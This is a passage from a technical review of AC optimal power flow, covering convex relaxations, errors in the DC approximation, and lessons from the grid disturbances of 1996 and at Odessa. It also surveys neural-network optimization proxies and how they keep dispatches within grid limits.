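A set of solutions is convex if every point on the straight line between any two solutions is also a solution. In a convex problem, a solution that no nearby solution improves on is the best overall. The products, sines and cosines in the AC equations make the problem non-convex. The set of allowed dispatches can curve inwards or split into separate pieces, and a solver that starts in one piece may never reach the others.

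Bienstock and Verma (2015), in *Strong NP-hardness of AC power flows feasibility*, prove that deciding whether a grid has a workable operating point is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof builds a five-bus network in which a tightly limited line forces the angles at two buses to stay almost equal. Because flow depends on the sine of the angle, the network can then carry either less than 0.16 units of power or between 0.77 and 0.89. These two ranges represent "false" and "true". Copies of the network wired together encode a logic puzzle, and the whole grid can deliver a certain amount of power only if the puzzle has a solution. The model has no resistance and no limits on reactive power, so the sine alone is enough to make the problem hard.

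Finding a feasible dispatch is hard in the worst case, even for grids without loops. In *AC-Feasibility on Tree Networks is NP-Hard*, Lehmann, Grastien and Van Hentenryck (2014) connect many generators to one load. They choose the ratio of the load's real and reactive demands so that each line must either be idle or run at its maximum phase-angle difference. Finding a dispatch then amounts to picking whole numbers from a list that add up to a given total, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem.

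Real grids are much easier to solve than these constructions. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) cites an AC OPF with 78,484 buses that a solver finished in about 16 seconds on a graphics processor. Such solvers are local, but their answers are often good enough for security because anyone can substitute them into the equations and check the limits. However, a local solver cannot show that no cheaper dispatch exists, and if it finds no dispatch at all, it cannot show that none exists.

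### What a relaxation certifies

A convex relaxation can show both. It replaces the set of allowed operating points with a larger convex set that contains all of them. One common version introduces new variables, *c*ᵢᵢ = *V*ᵢ², *c*ᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢ*V*ⱼ cos θᵢⱼ and *s*ᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢ*V*ⱼ sin θᵢⱼ. The flows become linear in these variables, and most of the difficulty moves into a single equation per line,

$$c_{ij}^2+s_{ij}^2=c_{ii}\,c_{jj}$$

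The relaxation changes the equals sign to ≤, which makes the set convex, and drops the requirement that the angles add up consistently around loops.

The larger set contains every real operating point, so its cheapest point costs no more than the true optimum. If a local solver finds a dispatch at $100,000 an hour and the relaxation gives a lower bound of $97,000, no dispatch can be more than 3% cheaper. If the larger set is empty, the grid has no workable dispatch. *Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that use this to rule out regions of impossible operating points when generating training data for neural networks.

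However, the relaxation's cheapest solution may be physically impossible. Lehmann and colleagues' result implies that relaxations cannot always be exact, even on tree networks. Keskin (2026) finds a trade-off between tightness and computing time in *Comparative Evaluation of SDP, SOCP, and QC Convex Relaxations*.

In *Strengthening AC optimal power flow relaxation through offline bound tightening*, An, Crozier and Dey (2026) narrow the larger set by computing upper and lower limits for each variable. Computing these limits separately for each case left an average gap of 3.80% between the bound and the best known dispatch. Computing them once in advance, for a whole range of demands on a fixed network, left an average gap of 4.32% and was about 272 times faster on average. The second method is more useful to a verifier because its limits hold for every demand in the range.

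### How large are the DC approximation's errors?

*Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (Baker, 2019) shows that no DC dispatch can satisfy the AC equations exactly. The DC equations, added up over all buses, make total generation equal total demand, but in the AC model generation must exceed demand because lines lose some power as heat. The DC approximation is therefore not a relaxation of the AC model, and a proof about the DC model does not automatically hold for the AC model. In practice, some generators make up the losses, and operators adjust the DC dispatch until it passes an AC check.

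The errors are small on a lightly stressed grid. *Assessing Power Flow Controllability via Variable Line Reactance* (2025) reports an average discrepancy in line flows of about 1.14% on a 46-line test system under nominal conditions. Johnson and Shin estimated the smallest repair that would make DC dispatches AC-feasible across a standard library of test grids. On average, generators with 15.6% of total capacity had to change their output, and costs ended up 1.10% above the AC optimum. Solutions from two convex relaxations needed slightly more adjustment but cost less, at 0.68% and 0.78% above the optimum. Even AC solutions needed some repair if the solver stopped early, at a tolerance of one part in 10,000. Johnson and Shin's figures are probably optimistic, since their method lets voltages and reactive power adjust freely.

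DC power flow errors grow when a study loads the grid to its limits. Wan, Silva-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *AC Assessment of DC Power Flow Screening for Data Center Hosting Capacity*, calculated how large a data centre each of 123 buses on a synthetic Texas grid could support. DC screening overestimated the capacity at 113 of them, and the median overestimate across all 123 was 43%. A one-gigawatt project passed the DC test at every bus but exceeded the AC capacity at 37, including one in Brownsville where the AC capacity was only 146 MW.

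Every case had plenty of real power, and the problem was reactive power. A one-gigawatt data centre in this study draws 203 Mvar of it. Of the 113 failing plans, 111 overloaded a line or transformer, and 100 required more reactive power from at least one generator than it could produce. The error also varied too much from place to place for a single safety factor to correct it.

Results vary similarly in long-range planning. In *Time to AC-t* (2026), plans based on DC and AC models differed in a zone's annual generation by a median of 4.8% in Texas and 22.6% in Germany. *Improving Operational Feasibility in Large-Scale Power System Planning* (2026) found that, in a scenario dominated by solar, wind and batteries, the solver often could not find an AC solution for plans from a lossless DC model.

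Titz and colleagues built a better linear model by linearising the full AC equations around the grid's present state, so it includes voltage and reactive power. When they simulated splitting a substation in two, the voltage on one side fell from 225 to 198 kilovolts, and their model predicted 201. For grids of several thousand buses, the model computes over a million power flows a second on a graphics processor, compared with fewer than 200 for a conventional AC program on one processor core. That is fast enough to screen thousands of proposed actions against every single-component outage. The model is least accurate when voltages are outside their limits. In those cases it usually predicts that a violation will occur but not how large it will be.

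### Data the equations depend on

The AC equations are only as accurate as the values put into them. Line resistance rises by about 4% for every 10 °C that the metal warms, and an error in reactance changes the calculated split of power between paths. In the first three-bus example, dispatching 60 MW from A and 30 MW from B loads the direct line to exactly 50 MW, its limit. If each line's true reactance could differ from the database value by up to 5%, the direct line could carry up to 51.6 MW.

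Wrong switch positions are worse, because the model then includes a line that is disconnected or omits one that is connected. On 14 August 2003, in the hours before a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, the Midwest coordinator's software could not match its measurements to its model because the model showed an out-of-service line as in service.

That software was a state estimator, a program that works out the present voltages and angles from noisy meters. Let *x* stand for all the unknown voltages and angles, *z*ₘ for the reading of meter *m*, *h*ₘ(*x*) for the reading that the AC equations predict, and σₘ for the meter's typical error. The estimator solves

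$$\min_x\ \sum_m\left(\frac{z_m-h_m(x)}{\sigma_m}\right)^2$$

The estimate gives more weight to accurate meters. If two meters measure the same flow, one reading 92 MW with a typical error of 1 MW and the other 89 MW with a typical error of 2 MW, the estimate is 91.4 MW. A reading that remains far from its predicted value suggests a faulty meter or a wrong switch position, and the program can discard the reading and solve again. But this test requires more meters than unknowns, and it misses errors that are consistent with one another. Any remaining error affects dispatch programs and neural networks that use the estimate as input.

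Load is uncertain in a different way. Operators can measure how much power a town uses now, but a security study needs to know how that would change if the voltage fell. A common formula is

$$P=P_0\,(\alpha V^2+\beta V+\gamma),\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$$

where *P*₀ is the demand at nominal voltage. At 0.9 pu, a load made up entirely of simple heaters (α = 1) draws 81% of its usual power, while one whose electronics hold their power constant (γ = 1) still draws 100%. Motors follow neither pattern exactly, and the mix changes with the hour and the season. Forecast errors and large computing loads add further uncertainty.

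A conventional generator's first response to a fault depends on its mass and windings, but an inverter at a solar, wind or battery plant responds according to its control code and protection settings, which manufacturers often keep private. Grid engineers may receive a generic model with adjustable parameters, or a compiled program that they can run but not read. Two inverters with identical ratings can respond to the same fault in opposite ways, and a software update can change the response without visibly changing the plant.

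### Phasors and waveforms

A power flow calculation gives only the state in which the grid would settle. Two kinds of simulation show how the grid changes over time. Phasor simulation represents the voltage at each bus by a magnitude and an angle that change slowly compared with the alternating voltage itself. Electromagnetic-transient (EMT) simulation computes the actual waveform on each of a line's three wires, or phases.

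| Method | Typical time step | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power flow | None | Whether and how the grid reaches the settled state | Seconds or less |
| Phasor simulation | Milliseconds | Events within a cycle, differences between phases, fast inverter controls | Practical for a whole interconnected grid |
| EMT simulation | About 10 microseconds | Whatever the equipment models leave out | Usually limited to part of a grid |

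Most large dynamic studies use the phasor method and also assume that the three phases are perfectly balanced, a simplification called positive sequence. This assumption works reasonably well for the slow swings of large generators, but poorly for single-phase faults, the most common kind, when the outcome depends on what an inverter's protection does within a few milliseconds.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Power Flow and Electromagnetic Transient Modeling*, found that running an EMT simulation until it settled took about six million times as long as a power flow calculation on grids of 4 to 16 buses. They also found that the two methods can give different settled states. On a 39-bus grid with mostly inverter-based generation and a 13% increase in load, power flow gave an acceptable voltage of 0.995 pu at one bus, while the EMT simulation settled at 0.923 pu, well below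 the usual minimum of 0.95 pu.

They then removed generators one at a time. For the outages where power flow found a solution, it reported two overloaded lines where EMT simulation found four, and 68 voltage violations where EMT found 24. It undercounted overloads because it assigned the whole power shortfall to a single generator, which relieved lines elsewhere, and overcounted voltage violations because it assumed that motors keep drawing full power at low voltage. A power flow that shared the shortfall more realistically among generators and let loads vary with voltage did much better, finding seven of the eight line overloads across all the outages and 40 of the 43 voltage violations.

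Gao and colleagues' own program solves directly for the state the EMT model would settle into. It matched the EMT violation counts and took two to three times as long as power flow on the small grids. It is a large improvement for checking limits after an outage, provided the grid survives the transition. Only a simulation through time can show whether an inverter trips before the grid settles.

### Two failures of the standard model

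On 10 August 1996, a series of line outages in the Pacific Northwest set off power swings between the northern and southern parts of the western North American grid. The swings grew until the grid broke into four islands, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. When engineers simulated the event with the standard planning model, the swings died away and the grid stayed intact.

The modellers had to change several parts of the model together to reproduce the recording. They switched off the governor response of many thermal plants, which had not raised their output as the model assumed they would. They represented the controls of the large direct-current link between Oregon and Los Angeles in more detail, and they modelled much of the load as motors. Western utilities then began to require tests of individual generators. The corrected model fitted the event well, but one recording can't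 show that each correction was right, because errors in two of them could cancel out.

Inverter-based plants in Texas responded unexpectedly to a fault on 9 May 2021. A surge arrester had failed at a gas-fired plant near Odessa, causing a fault on one phase. According to NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), breakers cleared it within three cycles (a twentieth of a second), and voltages in the area recovered almost at once. The gas plant lost 192 MW. Solar plants up to 200 miles away cut their output by 1,112 MW and wind plants by 36 MW, for a total loss of 1,340 MW. The solar and wind plants' own controls and protection reduced their output; the fault did not disconnect any of them.

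The largest cause was a loss of synchronism in the phase-locked loop, the part of an inverter's software that tracks the angle of the grid's voltage. It accounted for 389 MW, according to TRC's *NERC Issues Odessa Texas Disturbance Report*. A fault can shift that angle abruptly, and some inverters shut down in response. Others tripped on brief overvoltages at their terminals. At some plants the inverters paused during the fault as designed, but the plant's central controller then interfered with their recovery.

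NERC concluded that conventional positive-sequence models were too coarse to show these trips. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) studies could have revealed all of them before the plants were connected, but few developers or grid companies ran them. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Follow-Up*, a white paper by its working group on inverters, describes plants joining the grid after studies too weak to find such problems. Some protection settings were hard-coded in the inverters and missing from the documents that auditors checked. NERC called for EMT models and studies of all new inverter-based plants, and for rules that test a plant's performance as well as its paperwork.

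A larger disturbance hit the same area on 4 June 2022. *2022 Odessa Disturbance Update* (Gravois, 2022) gives figures from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. Another arrester failed, and breakers again cleared the fault within three cycles. This directly disconnected 542 MW of thermal generation. Fourteen solar sites then dropped 1,709 MW, and a gas-fired plant in South Texas lost another 309 MW, bringing the total to 2,560 MW. Large customers who had agreed to act as reserve automatically shed 1,116 MW of demand. *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, from ESIG, an association of grid engineers, notes that neither the plants' models nor the reliability studies had adequately captured how the inverters would behave.

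In both years the AC equations for the lines around Odessa were correct, and the error was in the description of the equipment.

### Model validation in 2025 and 2026

Engineers usually validate a plant's model by replaying a real disturbance. They feed the voltage and frequency recorded at the plant's connection point into the model, then compare the real and reactive power it predicts with what the plant delivered. They adjust the parameters until the two agree within a tolerance. This method needs recorders fast enough to capture the event. It also tests only the conditions that occurred, so a protection setting that no past fault has triggered remains untested.

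North American regulators have been making model validation compulsory. In October 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write new standards for inverter-based plants, covering data sharing, model validation, planning studies and performance, with the last batch due in November 2026. In May 2025 NERC issued a highest-level alert on the performance and modelling of these plants. Wan and colleagues describe another alert, issued in May 2026 for large computing loads, in which NERC asks for each load's expected power factor (the ratio of real to total power) and for better system studies. The second alert suggests that the Odessa problem is recurring on the demand side, where large electronic equipment is being connected faster than engineers can obtain good models of it.

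Gao and colleagues note that engineers increasingly use detailed EMT simulations for stability studies they once did with phasors. But a more detailed model has more parameters to get wrong, and its extra precision is of little value if its settings differ from those used in the field.

### Can a model contain every behaviour of the real grid?

Verification requires a sound over-approximation, a model whose set of possible behaviours includes everything the real grid could do. It does not have to predict the grid's behaviour exactly. If every behaviour in the set stays within the limits, so does the grid. The set also contains behaviours that could never happen, and some of these may break a limit, which causes false alarms.

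For a network with known switch positions, a verifier can guarantee that flows stay within limits by using a convex relaxation, such as that of An and colleagues, and a range for every uncertain number. In the three-bus example with reactances known to within 5%, the generator at A can produce at most about 55.2 MW, instead of 60, if the direct line is to stay within 50 MW for every combination of reactances in the range. B must supply the rest, which raises the hourly cost from $3,600 to about $3,743. Better measurements would narrow the range and reduce the added cost. In a full AC version, the verifier also has to allow for the solver's numerical tolerance and for the way load changes with voltage. The load allowance matters because, in Gao and colleagues' low-voltage case, a relaxation of the ordinary power flow equations with constant-power loads is not guaranteed to contain the state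 in which the EMT model settled.

Movement through time needs another ingredient. Let *x* now be the full state of the grid, including generator speeds and controller settings, and *u* the control action. A standard form is

$$\dot x=f(x,u,d)+w,\qquad d\in D,\quad \|w\|\le \bar w$$

where *D* is the range of possible demands and parameters, and *w* is any modelling error up to a fixed size. The verifier must consider every *d* and every *w* that the limits permit. For a conventional generator, engineers can test the machine and choose *w̄* with a margin, although a finite set of tests supports such a bound without proving it.

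For an inverter running unknown code, there may be no useful bound of this kind, because a trip takes the output from full power to zero in an instant. The model could instead include the trip as a possible behaviour. A cautious model might allow every solar plant within 200 miles of a fault to drop to any output between its present level and zero. That range would have included the solar losses of May 2021. But a dispatch that is secure against all these possible drops must hold enough reserve to replace all the solar power in that area at any moment, which would be very expensive on a sunny day in West Texas. If manufacturers disclosed their code, or guaranteed limits on how their inverters respond, the set of possible behaviours could be much smaller.

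Even the cautious version would not have been sound, because it covers only solar plants. In June 2022 the Texas grid also lost 309 MW from a gas-fired plant in another part of the state. A recorded event like this can prove that a model's set is too small, but the set could still be too small even if every recorded event fit within it.

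## How do learned optimizers choose a dispatch that respects grid limits?

A conventional solver already returns a dispatch that respects every limit in its model, so the reason to use a learned optimizer is speed. US market operators recompute the dispatch every five minutes. Conventional solvers easily meet that deadline when the problem leaves out contingencies. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) reports average solving times from 13 milliseconds on a 300-bus grid to just under five seconds on a 30,000-bus grid.

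N-1 security makes the problem far larger. On a grid of 6,515 buses, a model covering 657 generator outages and 6,474 line outages has 130.7 million constraints. The leading exact method needed at least 4,648 seconds (about 77 minutes) to solve it. On a grid half that size, the same method took nearly two hours on average and over four hours in the worst case.

Operators would also like to know how risky the next 24 hours are, which requires simulating many scenarios for demand, wind and sun. Each scenario requires 288 dispatches, one every five minutes. According to Van Hentenryck, a solver takes about 15 minutes to compute all 288 and a neural network takes about 5 seconds, and a useful risk estimate needs thousands of scenarios.

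Such a network, called an optimization proxy, takes little extra effort to make fast. Keeping its dispatch within grid limits is harder, and the main approaches offer different guarantees.

| Approach | What holds for every input | What can still fail | Grid model in the work below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in training | Nothing | Any limit | DC and AC |
| Proportional repair | Power balance and generator limits | Line limits | DC |
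| Bisection from a known safe point | All limits in the model | Cost may be above the optimum | AC |
| Tightened limits inside a solver | Limits on the intact grid | Limits after an outage | DC |
| Cost certificate with a solver as backup | Cost within a chosen tolerance | Line limits, if overloads only carry a penalty | DC |
| Solver steps as network layers | All limits, once the steps converge | Limits, if the program stops early | DC |

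Most of these guarantees concern the DC approximation, so an AC check still has to follow.

### Penalties in training

The simplest proxy learns from solved examples. Training reduces the distance between the network's dispatch, *ŷ*, and the solver's, *y*. To discourage violations, the designer adds two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|y-\hat y\|+\lambda\,|h(\hat y)|+\nu\,\max(0,-g(\hat y))$$

Here *h* is the error in equations that must hold exactly, such as power balance, and *g* is the margin to a limit, which is negative when the dispatch violates that limit. After each round of training, the program raises λ and ν in proportion to the remaining violations, then trains the network again. Van Hentenryck reports that this reduces violations, sometimes substantially, but that the network almost always violates some constraint on cases it has not seen.

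Learned optimizers often fail to meet even the most basic requirement, power balance. In tests on six grids, networks with no repair step never met it. DC3, which adjusts the network's output towards the limits in a fixed number of steps, met it in every case on a 300-bus grid but in only 5 to 7% of cases on a 6,470-bus model of the French grid.

Penalties do little better under the AC model. Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, tested several neural networks on a 118-bus grid. A penalty cut the average error in the power balance equations from 0.215 to 0.158 pu, which is still about 16 MW on the usual scale of 100 MW per unit. Clipping every output to its permitted range eliminated the reported limit violations but raised the balance error to 0.220 pu. The grid cannot be in a state that violates the balance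 equations, so its real voltages and flows would differ from the ones the neural network returned. A network with 50 neurons per layer instead of 472 had a balance error of 0.040 pu after clipping, and its smaller size also makes it easier to verify.

### Repair and projection

The designer can instead correct the dispatch after the neural network produces it. A projection replaces it with the closest dispatch that satisfies every constraint in the model. Finding that dispatch is itself an optimisation problem about as hard as the original OPF, so this method loses most of the neural network's speed advantage.

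Proportional repair is much cheaper and covers fewer limits. If the network's total output falls short of demand, *D*, every generator moves the same fraction of the way to its maximum:

$$\tilde p_i=\hat p_i+\zeta\,(p_i^{\max}-\hat p_i),\qquad \zeta=\frac{D-\sum_i\hat p_i}{\sum_i p_i^{\max}-\sum_i\hat p_i}$$

If the total is too high, the generators all move towards their minimum in the same way. Suppose the first three-bus grid has 90 MW of demand at C, and the generators at A and B can produce up to 100 and 40 MW. The network returns 60 MW for A and 20 MW for B, which is 10 MW short. The spare capacity is 60 MW, so ζ is one sixth, and the repaired outputs are 66.7 and 23.3 MW. Together they meet the demand, but the direct line from A to C now carries 52.2 MW, which exceeds its limit of 50 MW.

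Van Hentenryck's proxy uses this repair and a second one that restores the required reserve. Together, the repairs always find a dispatch that meets both requirements if one exists. Line limits are soft in this model, as in US markets, so an overload is permitted but adds a large penalty to the cost.

Because the repair is a simple formula, it can be included in training, so the network learns to produce outputs that are still cheap after repair. Training doesn't need solved examples, because it can minimise the cost of the repaired dispatch directly. The average cost, including penalties, was 0.19 to 0.33% above the optimum on grids of 9,241 to 30,000 buses, and 1.68% above it on the French grid. A graphics processor handled 256 cases in about 10 milliseconds.

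*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) extends repair to the nonlinear power flow equations, for small resources such as rooftop solar and batteries. A simple rule first supplies a dispatch safely inside the limits. The program then searches along the line from that dispatch to the neural network's dispatch for the last safe point. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half of the line that contains the boundary, and repeats. Each test only evaluates the limits, so the whole repair takes about as long as running the neural network, and the dispatch it returns has passed the check.

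### Limits built into the calculation

Some limits can be built into the network's design. For example, if the final layer can only output values between 0 and 1, and these are scaled to each generator's range, the dispatch will never exceed a generator limit. Line limits are harder to build in because the flow on each line depends on many generators.

One solution is to keep a small solver and let a neural network adjust its inputs. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Parametric Approximation for Security-Constrained DC-OPF*, Anrrango, Quisaguano and colleagues (2026) trained a network to map demand to a factor α between 0 and 1 for each line. A solver then finds the cheapest dispatch with every line limit multiplied by its α. The solver's problem contains no contingencies, so it stays the size of an ordinary DC OPF.

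The second three-bus grid shows why this can work. Its secure dispatch holds bus 1 to 80 MW, and bus 2 supplies the other 70 MW. An ordinary OPF gives the same dispatch if the limit on line 1–3 is lowered from 160 MW to 76.7 MW, an α of 0.48. If demand falls to 140 MW, the limit has to be 73.3 MW. Because the right α changes with demand, a neural network has to predict it.

Since α never exceeds 1, any dispatch the solver finds respects the line limits on the intact grid. Security after an outage depends on how well the neural network has learned the factors. The paper uses the corrective form of security and measures any remaining failure as load the operator would have to disconnect. On grids of 57, 118 and 200 buses, with the 20% most critical contingencies, the average error in total cost was 0.30%, 1.08% and 0.24%, and the worst-case error was 5.12%. An ordinary DC OPF that ignored contingencies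 had average errors of 6 to 18%.

### Networks that bound their own cost error

A dispatch can satisfy every limit and still be needlessly expensive. Previous studies found learned optimizers with an average cost error below 1% and a worst case above 100%. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) addresses this problem by training two networks together. One returns a dispatch, and the other returns prices that establish a lower bound on the cost of any dispatch.

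In the first three-bus grid, A's power costs $30 per megawatt-hour and B's costs $60. Suppose that the first network returns 59 MW for A and 31 MW for B, at a cost of $3,630 an hour. The second network returns a price of $88 for each megawatt-hour delivered at C and a charge of $87 for each megawatt-hour sent over the direct line. Two thirds of A's output uses that line, so A's power is worth 88 − 58 = $30 after the charge, no more than it costs. One third of B's output uses it, so B's power is worth 88 − 29 = $59, also no more than it costs. For any dispatch that meets the demand and respects the line limit, it follows that

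$$30p_A+60p_B\ \ge\ 88\,(p_A+p_B)-87\cdot\frac{2p_A+p_B}{3}\ \ge\ 88\cdot 90-87\cdot 50=3570$$

No acceptable dispatch costs less than $3,570, so the one from the first network is at most $60, or 1.7%, too expensive. The true optimum is $3,600 and the real excess is $30, but the program doesn't need either figure to decide whether to use the dispatch. It uses the dispatch if the operator tolerates a 2% excess, but if the operator tolerates only 1%, it discards the dispatch and calls a conventional solver.

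Klamkin and colleagues tested the method on 240,000 cases of a 9,241-bus European grid. The two networks processed all of them in 0.64 seconds on a graphics processor, while a conventional solver took 711 seconds, assuming perfect use of 24 processors. When the solver handled the cases that failed the test, the combined method was about 1,100 times faster than the solver alone at a tolerance of 2%, 925 times faster at 1% and at most 82 times faster at 0.5%.

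The certificate covers cost under a DC model with no contingencies. Line limits are again soft, so a certified dispatch may overload a line. However, the overload penalty is included in the cost, so a large, avoidable overload would normally widen the gap enough to trigger the solver.

Van Hentenryck describes a related pair of neural networks for N-1 security. The first predicts only the normal dispatch. A search routine then calculates the remaining generators' automatic response to each generator outage by adjusting one common signal until supply matches demand. The second network estimates a separate set of penalties for each case, which guide training but do not certify the result. He applies this method to grids of up to 6,515 buses with 7,131 generator and line outages, which is far closer to full N-1 than the other learned methods here. The method penalizes overloads but does not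 rule them out. It also does not guarantee power balance after a generator outage, although balance held in the experiments once training was complete.

### Loop-OPF

Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Loop-OPF*, go further and build the network out of a solver. Each layer carries out one step of an established optimisation method, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which adjusts prices and outputs in turn. With linear costs, one step is

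$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\sigma_\lambda\Big(\sum_i d_i-\sum_i p_i\Big)$$

$$\nu_\ell\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \nu_\ell+\sigma\,(f_\ell-F_\ell)\big)$$

$$p_i\leftarrow\text{clip}\Big(p_i+\tau\big(\lambda-c_i-\sum_\ell H_{\ell i}\,\nu_\ell\big)\Big)$$

The price of power, λ, rises while demand exceeds generation. The charge for using line ℓ, ν, rises while its flow *f* exceeds its limit *F*. Each generator then increases its output if the price covers its cost, *c*, plus the charges for the lines it uses. "Clip" keeps that output within the generator's range. *H* is the extra flow on line ℓ for each additional megawatt from generator *i*. The same layer repeats until the values stop changing.

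Once the prices stop moving, supply equals demand and no line is overloaded, because otherwise a price would still be changing. For a convex problem such as DC OPF, the resulting dispatch is also the cheapest. This guarantee does not depend on the training. It also holds for outages that the training never included, because an outage changes only *H* and the limits, which are inputs.

Training Loop-OPF sets only the step sizes σ and τ, which in the experiments were two numbers per grid and took between 9 and 40 hours to tune. An untrained version with default step sizes converges toward the same answer, but training roughly halved the number of steps on the three congested grids. Loop-OPF is therefore closer to a well-tuned solver than to a network that has learned which dispatches are good.

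Chehade and Zhu tested Loop-OPF's security on a 300-bus grid, using the preventive form of SCOPF. They counted a dispatch as secure if it met every limit to within 0.001 MW, both on the intact grid and after each outage. Loop-OPF's dispatches passed in all 2,000 test cases without repair, while two neural baselines passed in 1.4% and 15.7% of cases. The baselines' worst overloads after an outage averaged 18.4 and 12.7 MW, so the strict tolerance does not explain their low pass rates. A repair step made both baselines secure in every case, but their dispatches then cost at least 0.39% more than the optimum, whereas Loop-OPF's cost was almost exactly optimal.

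The test covered outages of 32 lines, chosen because they carried the most power and would not split the grid if they failed. The grid has 411 branches and 69 generators, so the test included about 8% of the branches and no generator outages, well short of full N-1. It used the DC approximation of power flow. Chehade and Zhu note that the same steps also apply to the AC equations, although a converged answer may not be the best one in that case, and they do not test the AC version.

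The guarantee also requires the steps to converge. In a separate test on single outages not seen in training, the program ran for at most 600 steps, and the worst overload on a 1,354-bus grid averaged 1.6% of the line's rating. More steps reduce the error, but each takes about 1.55 to 1.95 milliseconds on the three smaller grids, so the 2,048 steps needed to reach full accuracy on the 300-bus grid would take three to four seconds. Van Hentenryck's conventional solver needed 13 milliseconds for an ordinary dispatch on the same grid. There is no evidence yet that Loop-OPF is faster than a solver, though the two problems and computers differ and Chehade and Zhu give no direct comparison.

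### Choosing which constraints to include

A learned selector can also predict which constraints will matter for the current demand, leaving an exact solver to find the dispatch using only those. Nearly all the constraints in a security problem have no effect on the answer. In the second three-bus grid, for example, the preventive dispatch depends on only one post-outage limit, the one on line 1–2 after the loss of line 1–3. Published speed-ups range from a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold.

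Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi (2026), in *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?*, compared such a selector with a method that involves no learning, in which the solver always enforces the same list of umbrella constraints. Umbrella constraints were originally defined as the smallest set that implies all the others. They use a practical variant, the set of all constraints that affected the optimum in at least one of a large sample of solved cases. Most of these constraints are unnecessary in any given case, but enforcing them does not change the optimal dispatch. A selector can therefore improve on the list only by saving computing time or by including a constraint that the list lacks.

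The selector was only slightly faster than the fixed list. On a 500-bus grid, solving the full problem took about 173 seconds. The selector cut this to 2.15 milliseconds, about 80,000 times faster, and the fixed list cut it to 2.22 milliseconds. The selector's first answer violated a limit in 4.6% of cases, while the fixed list's answer never did. Across 43 test grids of up to 9,591 buses, the list had a median of five constraints and a maximum of 279. Adding every double outage on a 118-bus grid raised the number of candidate constraints 90-fold, to 327,010, but the list grew only from 9 constraints to about 13.

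These results assume a fixed network, but operators regularly take equipment out of service for maintenance. On the 118-bus grid, a list compiled from 221 configurations, each with one component out of service, had 57 constraints and was still growing. In one test, a list of every constraint seen so far lacked a necessary one in 16.9% of new configurations. On a 2,000-bus grid, the list had only 8 to 10 constraints and the problem largely disappeared.

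Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi offer a statistical test for telling the two situations apart. They set aside *n* configurations, measure the share *R* in which a proposed list lacks a necessary constraint, and accept the list if

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,R+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The chance that the list fails on a new configuration is then at most α, if new configurations resemble the old ones. With 40 configurations set aside and no failures, the lowest α at which a list can pass is 1/41, or 2.4%. No list for the 118-bus grid passed at α = 5%.

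Learned schedules did better than fixed ones in unit commitment, the choice of which plants to run. A fixed schedule that covers every eventuality keeps unnecessary plants running, and even the best ones cost 4 to 12% more than the optimum. A neural network's schedules, with a repair step that switched on more plants where needed, came within 2.9% of the solver's cost on one grid and 0.2% on another. This method was 161 and 16 times faster than the solver, respectively, and met demand securely on all 73 test days. Without the repair step, the network's schedules failed on at least 95% of days. The daily demand profiles were synthetic, with only eight basic shapes, so real schedules may be harder to predict.

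All of this work used the DC approximation, where each extra constraint adds one row to a matrix. Under the AC model, each extra contingency adds a full set of power flow equations, so leaving out unnecessary contingencies saves much more computation. *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (Alizadeh, Zeynali and colleagues, 2026) studies a 118-bus problem in which each contingency adds roughly 2,500 variables and 3,200 constraints.

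The minimum security set contains the contingencies, and the individual limits within each, that an exact solver must include to keep the remaining violations below a chosen severity. A program builds the set by repeatedly solving a reduced problem, simulating every contingency with the AC equations, and adding the worst violations it finds. A neural network then learns to predict the finished set from the state of the grid.

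| Tolerated severity | Contingencies included | Solving time | Violations left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem | 140 | 152 s | None |
| 0 | 128 | 30 s | None |
| 0.1 | 69 | 21 s | 2 |
| 0.3 | 59 | 16 s | 2 |

The dispatch cost was essentially the same in all four rows. With no tolerated violations, the time fell by 80% even though 128 of the 140 contingencies were kept. Much of the time saved therefore presumably came from leaving out individual limits.

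Alizadeh and colleagues report the neural network's accuracy only on a smaller grid, with 60 buses and 41 contingencies. At a cautious setting, it found every contingency that mattered and kept an average of 16 to 22, depending on the tolerated severity. But a fixed list of 20 contingencies also covered all 5,000 operating points in their sample, so the network had little advantage in choosing whole contingencies. It may do better at choosing limits within each contingency, where it kept about two out of 296, but the paper doesn't compare this with a fixed list of limits.

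### Would a conventional solver and a check do as well?

Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi's results suggest a simple alternative to all these methods. The operator's software solves the problem with a short list of constraints, checks the answer against every contingency, adds any violated constraints and solves again until the dispatch passes every check. This needs no training. Klamkin and colleagues' conventional solver handles line limits in the same way, which made it about 250 times faster on the 9,241-bus grid than a standard formulation that includes every line. It needed about 0.07 seconds of processor time per dispatch. At that rate, the 288 dispatches of a simulated day would take 20 seconds, compared with the 15 minutes that Van Hentenryck gives for a conventional solver. The comparison is rough because the grids and models differ, but it shows how much a reported speed-up depends on the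 baseline solver.

Learned methods have the clearest advantage when there are very many cases. Klamkin and colleagues' 240,000 cases correspond to 10,000 simulated days at hourly resolution, and the proxy can rerun such a study within seconds as forecasts change. An error in one simulated day also matters much less than an error in an instruction to a power station. There is a good case for learning in unit commitment too, and perhaps in AC security problems, where even a 118-bus case took two and a half minutes to solve. The evidence is weakest for computing the next five-minute dispatch on a known network under the DC approximation, although that seems the most natural task for learned methods.

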